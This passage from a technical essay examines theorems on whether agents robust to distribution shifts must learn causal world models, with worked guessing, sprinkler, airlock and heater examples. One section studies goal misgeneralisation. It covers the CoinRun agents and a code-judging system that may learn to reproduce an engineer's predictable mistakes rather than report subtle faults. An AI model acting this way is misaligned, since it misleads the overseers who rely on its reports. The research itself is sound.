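Under do(X=0), guessing 0 is better than guessing 1 by 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. Under do(X=1), it is worse by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8. These are the same differences as in the original guessing task, where X causes Y and the prizes are fixed. The agent therefore switches at the same three points as before, and an investigator who assumes fixed prizes infers the values 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 and an arrow from X to Y that doesn't exist. Mixing do(Y=0) with do(Y=1) would not reveal the mistake, because the prizes return to normal whenever Y is forced.

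This example is contrived, but payoffs and environments do change together. For example, a hospital might penalise missed diagnoses more heavily during an epidemic. The investigator could handle this by adding the epidemic to the list of variables. Utility would then be a fixed function of a longer list, but the agent would also have to do well when the investigator changed the epidemic independently of everything else.

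### Agents with a different goal

So far we have assumed that the agent optimises something. Without that assumption, its choices are much harder to interpret. An agent that switches at 5/6 instead of 5/7 in the mixture of do(X=0) and do(Y=1) may have the false belief described earlier, that P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.6. Or it may know that the true value is 0.7 but be reluctant to guess 0 after someone has tampered with X. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to determine what such an agent wants. Theorem 1 avoids this difficulty by assuming zero regret, which rules out both explanations.

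An agent can also do well at its intended goal in training, then competently pursue a different goal in new conditions. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it with agents trained on Procgen, a set of randomly generated games designed to encourage robust behaviour.

The best-known case is CoinRun, a game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them even though only half were useful.

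Measured by coins collected, the CoinRun agents had high regret after the shift. Measured by reaching the end of the level, they may have had very little. The experiment doesn't show that they would reach the end under a large class of shifts, and "run right and avoid obstacles" describes their behaviour just as well as a goal does. (Their actions also change the environment, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply to them directly.)

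Suppose that in the guessing task, a lamp is on whenever Y is 1 and off whenever Y is 0. The agent still sees nothing before it guesses. Training rewards it for guessing Y correctly, but it learns to guess the state of the lamp. The two goals require the same guesses as long as nobody interferes with the lamp.

If the lamp jams in the off position, the agent always guesses 0. It then guesses Y correctly 40% of the time when it could have done so 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.2. If Y is also forced to 1, its regret is 1. In both cases, its regret for guessing the lamp's state is zero.

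The theorem still applies to this agent, but with the lamp as its goal. An investigator who knew this could recover the lamp's causes, Y and X, and the probabilities connecting them. The agent therefore has all the information it would need to guess Y well. Some substitute goals don't require this information. If Y had always copied X in training, an agent might have learned to guess X, which it could do perfectly under every shift without knowing anything about how X affects Y.

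An investigator who was wrong about the agent's goal would draw false conclusions. Suppose an investigator who wants to find out what causes Y thinks the lamp-guessing agent is trying to guess Y. With X forced to 0 and the lamp forced off, the agent guesses 0. The investigator mixes this with a state in which Y is 1 and the lamp is on. The agent considers only the lamp, so it switches its guess at q = 1/2, and the usual formula gives P(Y=0) = 1. With the lamp forced on, the same test gives P(Y=0) = 0. The investigator concludes that the lamp controls Y, when Y actually controls the lamp.

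Forcing Y to 1 and the lamp off would reveal the error, because an agent that wanted to guess Y would guess 1, but this one guesses 0. More generally, the method for finding unknown payoffs would show that the agent's choices depend on the lamp and not on Y. So an investigator with access to the full shift class can discover a substitute goal, provided the list of variables includes whatever the agent is pursuing.

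### Goals that training cannot distinguish

Developers usually have access to far fewer shifts. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if the two functions diverge substantially under other distributions, a training method that may produce any agent with optimal policies in training may produce one with the wrong goal. Their proof constructs an agent that has a correct causal model but optimises the wrong function everywhere, so more causal knowledge would not help it.

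The result shows only that this outcome is possible. Real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others, so they may rarely produce an agent with the wrong goal, or they may usually produce one if the wrong goal is easier to learn.

In a less severe case, the agent's actual goal remains statistically correlated with the intended one after a shift. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in new environments and extends them to this case. Friedl and colleagues point out that this leaves out goals that have no such correlation outside training.

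Situations that distinguish between two goals may occur in training too rarely to affect the average score much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high average score can produce agents with the wrong goal if these situations are rare enough, and that training to minimise the largest expected regret is robust to this problem. As before, training this way helps only with situations that occur in training. The 2021 experiments suggest that making the training environments more varied is a simpler remedy.

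Human feedback can become the substitute goal. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer. The engineer is always right in training, but the system later sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may report the faults or give the answer the engineer would have given, because its training data are equally consistent with both.

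If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the ambiguity is resolved in favor of the wrong behavior. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent with optimal policies must then reproduce the mistakes, because doing so earns the highest score. To do this robustly, the system would have to learn what misleads the engineer as well as what makes code correct.

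## Decisions that change the environment

The 2024 theorems cover only unmediated decisions, such as a guess that doesn't change the answer. Richens and Everitt write this premise as

Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅

which means that no descendant of the decision D is an ancestor of the utility U. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, describes the same condition as a property of the graph: the only directed path from the decision to the utility is the arrow D → U.

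Classification and regression satisfy the premise. A system that labels X-rays is scored on whether its label is right, and the label doesn't alter the bone. Most control problems and most of reinforcement learning don't satisfy it, because actions change the state of the world and the reward depends on that state.

Richens and Everitt point out that a Markov decision process, the standard model of such problems, can still be represented by a diagram with one decision, the choice of a whole policy, and one utility, the total discounted reward. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the chosen policy changes the states that determine the reward.

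They adopt the premise "to simplify our theoretical analysis". *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls it "pretty major", and Ceriscioli thinks it restricts the results to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Without the premise, the conclusion is false in some tasks, as a small change to the guessing task shows.

### Guesses that make themselves true

Suppose the agent's guess now influences X, which still causes Y with the same probabilities as before. Let a be the probability that X is 0 after a guess of 0, and b the probability that X is 0 after a guess of 1. Guessing 0 has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.6a, and guessing 1 has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.6b. The first minus the second is

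0.6(a + b) − 0.8

so the agent's preference depends only on the sum of a and b. The table shows three environments in which this sum is 1.

| P(X=0) after guessing 0 | P(X=0) after guessing 1 | Score of guessing 0 | Score of guessing 1 | Advantage of guessing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

In the first environment a guess tends to make itself true, in the second it has no effect, and in the third it tends to make itself false. In all three, an optimal agent guesses 1 and switches at q = 5/6 when the investigator mixes in do(Y=0). The other local interventions don't distinguish the environments either. Negating X or Y changes the formula, but a and b still appear only as a sum, and forcing either variable to a fixed value removes them. In all three environments, the investigator would conclude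 that X is 0 half the time and that the guess has no effect on it.

The direct effects of an action are hard to recover because a switching point gives only one equation, and once the decision affects X there are two unknowns, a and b. The agent doesn't need to know a and b separately, since it could be perfectly robust while knowing only that a + b = 1.

The proof also relies on a reference intervention that forces every chance variable and leaves a known gap between two decisions. If a decision affects the score only through the environment, forcing the whole environment makes all decisions equally good. The gap is then zero, so no mixture produces a switch. This can't happen in the tasks that the 2024 theorem covers because, as *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* notes, the unmediated premise and domain dependence together imply a direct arrow from the decision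 to the utility.

### What Ceriscioli and Mohan assume instead

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved their extension to decisions that change the environment by giving an algorithm that recovers the model. The algorithm appears with its full list of assumptions in a workshop paper from May 2025, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Like the 2024 theorem, it requires a complete list of variables, a known utility function, one decision, one utility, faithfulness, and a shift class that contains all mixtures of local interventions. The other assumptions are specific to this setting or stricter than before:

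- the agent is optimal under every shift, with no allowance for regret
- the decision has a direct arrow to the utility
- no single decision is best for every combination of values of the other variables that directly affect utility
- the investigator already knows the decision's neighbourhood: what the agent observes, which variables the decision directly affects, their other causes, and the arrows among all of these
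- the investigator also knows the probability tables of the variables that the decision directly affects.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policies determine the rest of the graph and the tables of all the other chance variables.

The algorithm, LearnCID, works back from utility as the 2024 proof does, but skips the variables that the decision directly affects. If a variable matters only because the agent observes it, the algorithm follows its path to the decision instead of to utility.

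Ceriscioli and Mohan's worked example is the guessing task with an added arrow from the guess to X. Forcing X stops the guess from influencing it, so neither guess can affect Y, and the usual argument recovers Y's table and the arrow from X to Y. This extends the 2024 result to a task where the agent's decision changes the environment. The algorithm stops after recovering these because it was given X's table as an input.

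So the workshop paper goes too far in calling the unmediated premise "unnecessary", because it replaces the premise with knowledge of the direct effects of the agent's actions. The three environments in the table above show that the investigator needs some extra information of this kind.

### The sprinkler

Their main example is an agent that controls a garden sprinkler. The agent sees the month, the month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent gains utility if the grass is wet and loses some for using the sprinkler.

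The sprinkler directly affects the wetness of the grass, and the other cause of wetness is rain. If the assumption about the decision's neighbourhood is taken literally, the investigator already knows every arrow in this example and the conditional probability table for wetness. The investigator then has to find only the probability of each month and the probability of rain in each month.

The natural utility function also violates the algorithm's assumption that no single decision is best both when the grass is wet and when it is dry. Suppose wet grass scores 1, using the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and the grass is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on. If someone forces the grass to be wet or dry, leaving the sprinkler off is better by 0.3 either way. Yet the task is domain dependent, because the agent should use the sprinkler if the chance of rain is below 0.7 and leave it off if the chance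 is higher.

There is an easy way around this. The investigator knows how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass, so wetness can be folded into the utility function:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sprinkler off | 1 | 0 |

Utility now depends only on the decision and the rain, which the decision doesn't affect, so the task has become unmediated and the 2024 theorem applies. If the real chance of rain is 0.8, the investigator can mix the original environment, with probability q, and do(no rain), with probability 1 − q, which makes the chance of rain 0.8q. With the month hidden, the agent starts leaving the sprinkler off when 0.8q passes 0.7, at q = 0.875. The investigator can then recover the real chance of rain as 0.7/0.875 = 0.8.

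Whether a task counts as mediated therefore depends partly on how the investigator describes it. Prescribing a painkiller is a mediated decision if the patient's pain is a separate variable. It is unmediated if the utility function includes how much good the drug does for each disease, in which case knowledge of the drug's direct effect is part of the "known" utility function.

Folding is enough when every variable the decision directly affects is a direct input to utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm improves on folding when the effects pass through further variables whose tables the investigator doesn't know, such as when a guess changes X and X changes Y.

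### When direct effects can be recovered

In some environments the investigator doesn't need to know the direct effects in advance. Return to the guess that influences X, and add a third variable, Z, that doubles the prize for a correct guess of 0 when it is 1. The guess doesn't affect Z. With Z forced to 0, the advantage of guessing 0 is 0.6(a + b) − 0.8, as before. With Z forced to 1, it is

2(0.1 + 0.6a) − (0.9 − 0.6b) = 1.2a + 0.6b − 0.7

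The investigator can solve for a and b because these two equations are different. The second advantage is 0.44, 0.2 and −0.04 in the three environments of the earlier table, so the agent's choices now distinguish those environments. An agent that is also robust to shifts in Z must know what effects its own guesses have.

A weaker assumption, such as that some shift changes the stakes of one decision more than those of another, might replace prior knowledge of the direct effects in many tasks. Ceriscioli notes that what is identifiable depends on the assumptions made about the task, the agent and the investigator's prior knowledge, and lists finding the strongest combinations as future work.

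### Cost and imperfect agents

Ceriscioli and Mohan estimate the running time of LearnCID as, up to a constant factor,

n² bⁿ N(K + |D|) + n³ b²ⁿ

where n is the number of variables, b the largest number of values any of them has, N the number of draws used to locate a switch, K the cost of asking the agent for one policy, and |D| the number of decisions. For 20 binary variables, n²bⁿ is about 420 million, and this is before multiplying by the number of draws. The second term, for filling in the tables, is about 9 × 10¹⁵. In an interview with AIhub, *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said that the algorithm "mainly serves a theoretical purpose" and that no scalable version yet existed.

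The NeurIPS version of the result still assumes optimal policies. The workshop paper describes regret-bounded agents as an extension in progress, and Ceriscioli's 2026 thesis outline treats suboptimal agents as a further topic. The mediated theorem therefore corresponds to Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper and has no counterpart to Theorem 2. This gap is serious because no trained system is exactly optimal under every shift.

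### Several agents

If several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model. The investigator treats the other agents' decisions as chance variables and their policies as the probability tables for those variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan give two versions. In the first, the investigator knows what each of the other agents observes and assigns it a policy. In the second, the other agents follow fixed policies that the investigator doesn't know, and the algorithm recovers these policies along with the rest of the model. The policies must be faithful, meaning that each agent's choices must depend on what it observes.

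Once the model is complete, the investigator can calculate the best policy for any of the agents under any shift. Ceriscioli told AIhub that this could help transfer knowledge from a trained rover to a new drone working in the same place.

Recovering a causal model from one agent requires the other agents to keep their policies when the environment shifts. If they adapted, an intervention on one variable would also change the conditional probability tables for their decisions, and the investigator would be comparing different environments. The recovered model also covers only the causal ancestors of the first agent's utility. For example, high-altitude wind may be irrelevant to a rover, so a model recovered from the rover would omit it even if a drone needed it.

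### Decisions over many steps

To deal with sequences of decisions, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the algorithm to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). They unroll the process over time, so that each step has its own copy of the variables, a decision and a reward. The transition function then splits into one table per variable:

P(next state | state, action) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ at t + 1 | action at t, parents of vᵢ)

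where the parents may belong to the old state or the new one.

The algorithm needs only two consecutive steps. It keeps the second step's decision and reward, drops the first reward, and turns the first decision into a chance variable that follows any faithful policy. If the environment's rules don't change over time, the arrows within and between these two steps are the same at every step.

This partly solves the problem of direct effects. Most effects of an action in a POMDP appear at the next step. Because the first decision is now a chance variable, the investigator can force it and learn how it changes the second step's variables. The investigator needs to know in advance only the effects that occur in the same step as the decision.

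The agent must choose its second decision to maximise the reward at that step alone. Most reinforcement-learning agents instead maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, so they may accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later, and the investigator would mistake this for a fact about the current state. The two aims coincide at the last step of a task with a fixed end, so an investigator could use that step. The reward must also depend directly on the action, which rules out a board game whose only reward comes from the final position.

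If the rules change over time, a causal model learned from only two time steps may be misleading. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, an agent irrigates a farm. During the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so the algorithm would find no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture, but it would find one in the dry season. One remedy is to make the season a variable, but then the agent must do well when someone intervenes on the season. Another is to repeat the procedure for each pair of days, which requires a separate set of optimal policies for each pair.

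### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* instead keeps the same environment and varies the agent's goals. The agent's decisions can change the environment, and they have to, because the goals are to bring about certain states.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This is a strong condition because it excludes irreversible events such as breaking a vase. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise its actions.

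A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. It may also specify an action. Simple goals can be chained into a sequence, and a goal may give the agent a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs in order or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

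The competence premise is that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Here δ is a relative failure rate rather than a loss of utility.

The proof again works by finding a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light with probability 0.7, which the investigator doesn't know. The investigator lets the agent choose between two goals. One is to press a red button first and then have the light come on at most k times in ten pulls. The other is to press a blue button first and then have it come on more than k times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it considers more likely.

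With k = 6, the probabilities are 0.35 for "at most" and 0.65 for "more than", so an optimal agent presses blue. With k = 7, they are 0.62 and 0.38, so it presses red. A switch between 6 and 7 means the light comes on with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range would be about 0.69 to 0.70. In the ten-pull version, an agent with a failure rate of up to 50% could switch at most one value of k too early or too late.

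The agent pulls the same lever under both options, so there is only one unknown probability. The buttons only record the agent's choice. This avoids the problem with the self-fulfilling guess, where the two options were different actions with different unknown effects. The reachability condition matters because the agent must be able to return to the lever after every pull.

The theorem's error bound for a transition with probability P is

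error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of depth n allows (n − 1)/2 pulls, since each pull takes two sub-goals and the button takes one. When δ is zero, the bound equals the standard deviation of the proportion of successes in that many pulls. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Greater depth can compensate for a higher failure rate. If P is 0.5, a bound of 0.1 requires a depth of 51 for an optimal agent and 501 for one that may fall short of optimal by 90%. The paper concludes that an agent with long-term goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails. But Lu and colleagues showed that an imperfect agent may be unable to keep its failure rate below a fixed limit as goals get longer.

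### Short-sighted and random agents

A second theorem in the paper covers short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, an investigator cannot use its choices to derive a useful bound on any transition probability. The choices show which action is more likely to reach the goal, but they would be the same whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

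This is compatible with Ceriscioli and Mohan's treatment of POMDPs, where an agent that cares only about the current reward reveals the whole transition function, because their agent must do well after known interventions with some of its inputs hidden. It therefore has to work out the present state from what happened one step earlier. The mixtures also supply the known odds that the short-sighted agent's goals lack.

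*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, and then pursued the corresponding goal perfectly, would succeed half the time whatever the value of k. Its relative failure rate would never exceed 50%, even if it knew nothing about the lever.

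Below that limit, the investigator looks at which button the agent presses more often. The error bound for goals of depth 2m + 1, which allow m pulls, becomes

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

The next table compares the two bounds for P = 0.5 and a depth of 51.

| Highest failure rate | Error bound, no randomising | Error bound, randomising |
|---|---|---|
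| 4% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 49% | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.32 | none |

The bound for random agents still shrinks to zero as goals get longer, but it is almost useless at a depth of 51 if the agent's failure rate is close to one half.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. With ten pulls, the choice between "at most six" and "more than six" covers 1,024 different sequences of results. The new proof needs only goals that offer two sequences each. The number of goals in the premise grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. The error falls roughly as (log n)/n. The smaller set of goals makes the premise considerably more plausible, although the original proof also used only a small subset of the goals it assumed.

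### Transition probabilities and causal graphs

The theorem about goals recovers P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is causal knowledge because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it doesn't include the causal relations among the variables that make up a state unless the actions reveal them.

Suppose a state consists of X and Y from the original guessing task. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or press a button that draws new values for both variables. The button's results have the same probabilities in the reversed network, where Y causes X, so an agent could achieve every goal as reliably as possible without knowing which variable causes the other. If someone then held X at 0, the agent wouldn't know whether the button would give Y=0 with probability 0.7 or 0.4.

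The answer would change if a third action set X to 0 before Y was drawn. The transition probabilities for that action would include the 0.7. So if the agent has actions that set each variable separately, a model of its actions contains the same information as the causal graph. Few agents have that much control over their environment.

| | Many environments, unmediated | Many environments, mediated | Many goals |
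|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The environment | The goal |
| Can decisions change the environment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are imperfect agents covered? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct effects of actions | None to recover | Known in advance, apart from effects on the next step | Recovered |
| Causal relations among other variables | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered only if actions reveal them |

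Doing well at many goals therefore requires different knowledge from doing well in many environments. In the environments where a guess influences X, an agent that can bring about any sequence of values for X must know a and b separately, while an agent that is only robust to local interventions may know just their sum. Conversely, the agent with the button can be perfect at every goal and still fail as soon as X jams. The goal theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent would behave after a shift.

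## Domain dependence and the exclusion of special environments

The theorems exclude two kinds of environment. The domain dependence assumption excludes tasks in which one policy is optimal whatever the environment is like, and the qualifier "almost all" excludes environments whose probabilities satisfy certain exact equations. Both exclusions matter more when the agent has some regret, because an environment can be close to an excluded one without being excluded itself.

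### One policy for every environment

In symbols, domain dependence requires two distributions compatible with the diagram, P and P′, such that

π* ∈ argmax E_P[U] implies π* ∉ argmax E_P′[U]

so that no policy is optimal for both. Richens and Everitt show that this has three consequences in unmediated tasks:

- no decision is best in every state of the environment
- the agent cannot observe every cause of its score
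- the decision affects the score directly.

Suppose the guessing task had a third option, "pass", that always scored 1. No guess could do better, so an agent that always passed would have zero regret under every shift. The agent would not need to know anything about X or Y, so an investigator could learn nothing about them from its choices. The first consequence rules out this task.

The second consequence rules out a guessing task in which the agent always sees Y, because copying Y is optimal for every distribution. This exclusion is stricter than necessary. The shift class includes masking, and when the investigator hides Y, the agent has to rely on what it knows about X and Y. The proof would still work if this task were allowed, because it needs only the first consequence, which also implies the third.

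### When one policy is nearly good enough

Now suppose passing scores 0.95. The task is domain dependent, because guessing 0 is best under do(Y=0) and guessing 1 is best under do(Y=1). But no guess can score more than 1, so an agent that always passes has regret at most 0.05 under any shift. If δ is 0.05, we therefore can't infer anything about what an agent knows from its low regret.

If the agent had zero regret, the investigator could still recover the causal model. Under do(X=0), the agent passes. If the investigator instead applies do(X=0) with probability q and do(Y=0) otherwise, the probability of Y=0 is 1 − 0.3q, so the agent switches from guessing 0 to passing at q = 1/6. The investigator can then calculate P(Y=1 | X=0) as 0.05/q = 0.3. The next table shows how an agent with δ = 0.01 would affect this estimate for different values of passing.

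| Score for passing | Largest regret of always passing | Possible estimates of P(Y=0 given X=0) at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | none, as the agent may always pass |
| 1 | 0 | none, even at δ = 0 |

In tasks like this, a δ much less than 1 may still be too large, because it should be below the lowest regret bound that some fixed policy can meet. That bound is easy to calculate when the agent sees nothing. A fixed policy's regret is a convex function of the state probabilities, so it is largest when one state is certain. A tester can therefore find the policy's largest regret from the utility function alone, before testing any agent.

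This matters in practice because many tasks have a safe default. A medical assistant that refers every patient to a specialist may never be far from optimal if referrals carry little penalty. Its low regret would not then be evidence that it understands diseases.

### Why the exceptions have measure zero

After rescaling, each parameter of an environment can take any value from 0 to 1, so every environment with a given graph is a point in a cube with one dimension per parameter. In the guessing task, the possible values of P(Y=0 | X=0) and P(Y=0 | X=1) form a square. X has no effect on Y only if the two probabilities are equal, which happens along the diagonal of the square, a line with zero area.

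The other ways the proof could fail also correspond to polynomial equations. Richens and Everitt use Masashi Okamoto's (1973) lemma that the solutions to such an equation have measure zero unless every point is a solution. The proof has to exclude only finitely many of these solution sets, so their union also has measure zero.

Some of these exceptions are harmless. Richens and Everitt exclude ties between decisions only to simplify the proof. If P(Y=0 | X=0) were exactly 0.5, an agent that guessed 0 under do(X=0) would guess 1 in every mixture with do(Y=1) and switch to 0 only at q = 1. The usual formula would then correctly give a score difference of zero.

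One example offered as a genuine exception is a variable X that changes only the variance of utility. X affects Y, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance X, and utility is D + Y, where D is the agent's decision. The example is flawed because the largest D is best whatever Y is, so domain dependence already excludes this environment.

For example, suppose an agent is offered a bet on a variable Y, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Declining scores 0, and accepting scores Y + 0.2. If X is 0, Y takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 0.1 each. If X is 1, these probabilities are 0.4 each. Accepting has an expected score of 0.2 in both cases, so an agent that faced only shifts in X could ignore X, and the investigator's formula for P(X=0) would divide by zero.

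But the full shift class also includes a local intervention that turns every −1 into 0. Accepting then scores 0.3 on average if X is 0 and 0.6 if X is 1. An agent that handles this shift well, including in mixtures, must take P(X=0) into account, so the investigator could recover it, though the published proof doesn't use this intervention.

### Causes that cancel

Faithfulness is the best-known condition of this kind. It requires two variables to be dependent unless the structure of the graph makes them independent, so it excludes cases where causal paths cancel exactly.

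Suppose the agent has to guess whether a room will be warm tonight. The heater comes on during 60% of cold nights and 20% of mild nights. The table shows the probability that the room is warm.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mild night | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On cold nights, the room is warm with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. On mild nights, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.28. Cold weather cools the room directly but also makes the heater more likely to come on, and the two effects cancel. Someone who recorded only the weather and the room's temperature would find no relationship between them, and forcing the weather to be cold or mild would not reveal one either.

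The investigator in the proof would still find both causes by forcing both the weather and the heater at once, which reveals all four probabilities in the table. The investigator could also find out how common cold nights are, as long as the heater is held fixed. If the heater could respond to the weather, the formula would divide by zero.

The theorem therefore requires only that each arrow make a difference for at least one setting of the other variables, which is weaker than full faithfulness. An agent's choices can reveal such a difference only if the agent is robust to joint interventions, so this weaker assumption is enough only because the shift class is large.

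### Environments that people design

Many environments do not resemble random draws from the cube of parameters, so the measure-zero argument is less reassuring for them. In a board game or a computer program, most rules are deterministic, so the probabilities are 0 or 1. A fully deterministic environment is a corner of the cube, and all the corners together have zero volume, so a result that holds for "almost all" environments could still fail in any of these. Each one therefore needs its own check, though many cause no trouble. For example, if Y always copies X, the usual method correctly finds probabilities of 1 and 0.

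Deterministic rules can create a real exception, as an airlock shows. Smoke from outside enters the chamber only when the outer door is open, and smoke in the chamber enters the room only when the inner door is open. The two doors are never open together, and the chamber is always clean before either door opens. An agent has to guess whether the room contains smoke. Outside smoke is an ancestor of the agent's score in the graph, because each step from outside to the room has an effect for some position of the doors. But outside smoke never reaches the room, so an agent can be perfect without knowing anything about how common outside smoke is. No local intervention changes this, because none can open both doors at once.

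Symmetry can also hide causes. Suppose a game tosses two fair coins and sets Y to 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict Y. Forcing one coin to heads leaves the chance of a match at one half, and an investigator can see that coin's effect only by also holding the other fixed.

Feedback makes cancellation common because a control system exists to remove the effects of disturbances. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that adjusts its output to hold a quantity at a target, as a thermostat does. This quantity was the sum of the output and a random disturbance. Its correlation was 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, although both directly cause it. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance correlated at −0.999, although the disturbance affects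 the output only through the controlled quantity.

These results don't depend on finely tuned parameters. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine's speed steady. He argues that such cases differ from cancelling paths, that the traditional defences of faithfulness don't apply to them, and that they should be widespread. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that mechanisms that maintain equilibrium in complex evolved systems are also highly likely to violate faithfulness.

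These objections weaken the claim that exceptions are too rare to matter more than they weaken the theorem. Kennaway accepts that experiments can reveal the true causal relationships in a control system, and Weinberger thinks that causal inference still works if researchers use models at suitable time scales. The theorem needs such a model anyway, because its graphs cannot contain feedback loops. If the agent must also cope when someone disables the controller, it has to know what the disturbance would do, but otherwise it can remain ignorant of this.

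### Near-exceptions

An agent with some regret can also be ignorant when its environment is only close to one of the exceptions. Suppose the inner door of the airlock leaks, so smoke in the chamber reaches the room 5% of the time when that door is closed. An agent that assumes a perfect seal has a regret of at most 0.05, even if it knows nothing about the air outside.

Unlike exact exceptions, near-exceptions fill a positive share of the cube. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured this share for networks with linear effects and Gaussian noise. They drew the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1. They counted a network as nearly unfaithful if any correlation between two variables, with or without controlling for others, was at most a threshold λ in absolute value when the graph did not force it to be zero.

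In random networks of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, the share of nearly unfaithful networks was close to 100% for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. The share increased with more variables or more arrows. For a tree of p variables, in which only one path connects any two variables, they proved that the share is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

which is 61% for ten variables and λ = 0.1. Excluding weak arrows greatly reduced the problem in trees. It made hardly any difference in networks with many alternative paths, because strong effects can cancel too.

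These figures overstate the difficulty for the 2024 theorem, because they concern researchers who have only observational data. Uhler and colleagues point out that in their three-variable example, cancellation would not matter to someone who knew the variables' order in time, because that person could test each arrow separately. The investigator in the theorem can also do this, by forcing the other variables.

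But weak arrows remain a problem, and they are common in random environments. If P(Y=0 | X=0) and P(Y=0 | X=1) are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, there is a 19% chance that they differ by less than 0.1. In a chain of ten binary variables with random tables, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the nine arrows is this weak.

Long chains make this worse, as in the earlier example with links of strength 0.6. The typical strength (geometric mean) of a random arrow is about 0.22, so for a variable five links away from Y, an estimate to within 0.05 would require a regret bound of about 0.00006. An agent can therefore do very well even in ordinary random chains without knowing much about distant causes.

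### Causes that seem not to matter

A defender of the theorem could reply that any cause the investigator fails to detect barely matters. Richens and Everitt show that their method misses an arrow only if its effect is small relative to the agent's regret, whatever the values of the other variables. An agent that can ignore a cause and still keep its regret below δ loses at most δ by ignoring it.

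This is correct for one cause at a time, but several weak causes can matter together. Suppose Y has 20 causes, each of which changes the probability of Y=0 by 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the investigator might not find any of the 20 arrows. But changing all 20 causes at once could move the probability from 0.3 to 0.7, which changes the best guess from Y=1 to Y=0. Ignoring all of them would lower the probability of guessing correctly by 0.4.

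The reply also holds only for the shifts under which the agent's regret is known to be low. In the heater example, an agent that always guesses "not warm" has zero regret no matter how the weather changes, because the probability of a warm room stays at 0.28. If the heater gets stuck on during a mild night, the probability rises to 0.6 and the agent's regret is 0.2. A tester who varied only the weather would not discover this regret, however many nights the test lasted.

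## Robustness only to the shifts an agent has met

Most evidence about real agents resembles the weather-only test of the heater example: it covers the changes they have met and leaves out many others. To see what such an agent must know, we can consider every causal model in which its behaviour would count as good. If Σ is now any class of shifts under which the agent is known to do well, its set of compatible models is

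C(Σ, δ) = all models M′ in which the policy π_σ has a regret of at most δ, for every σ in Σ

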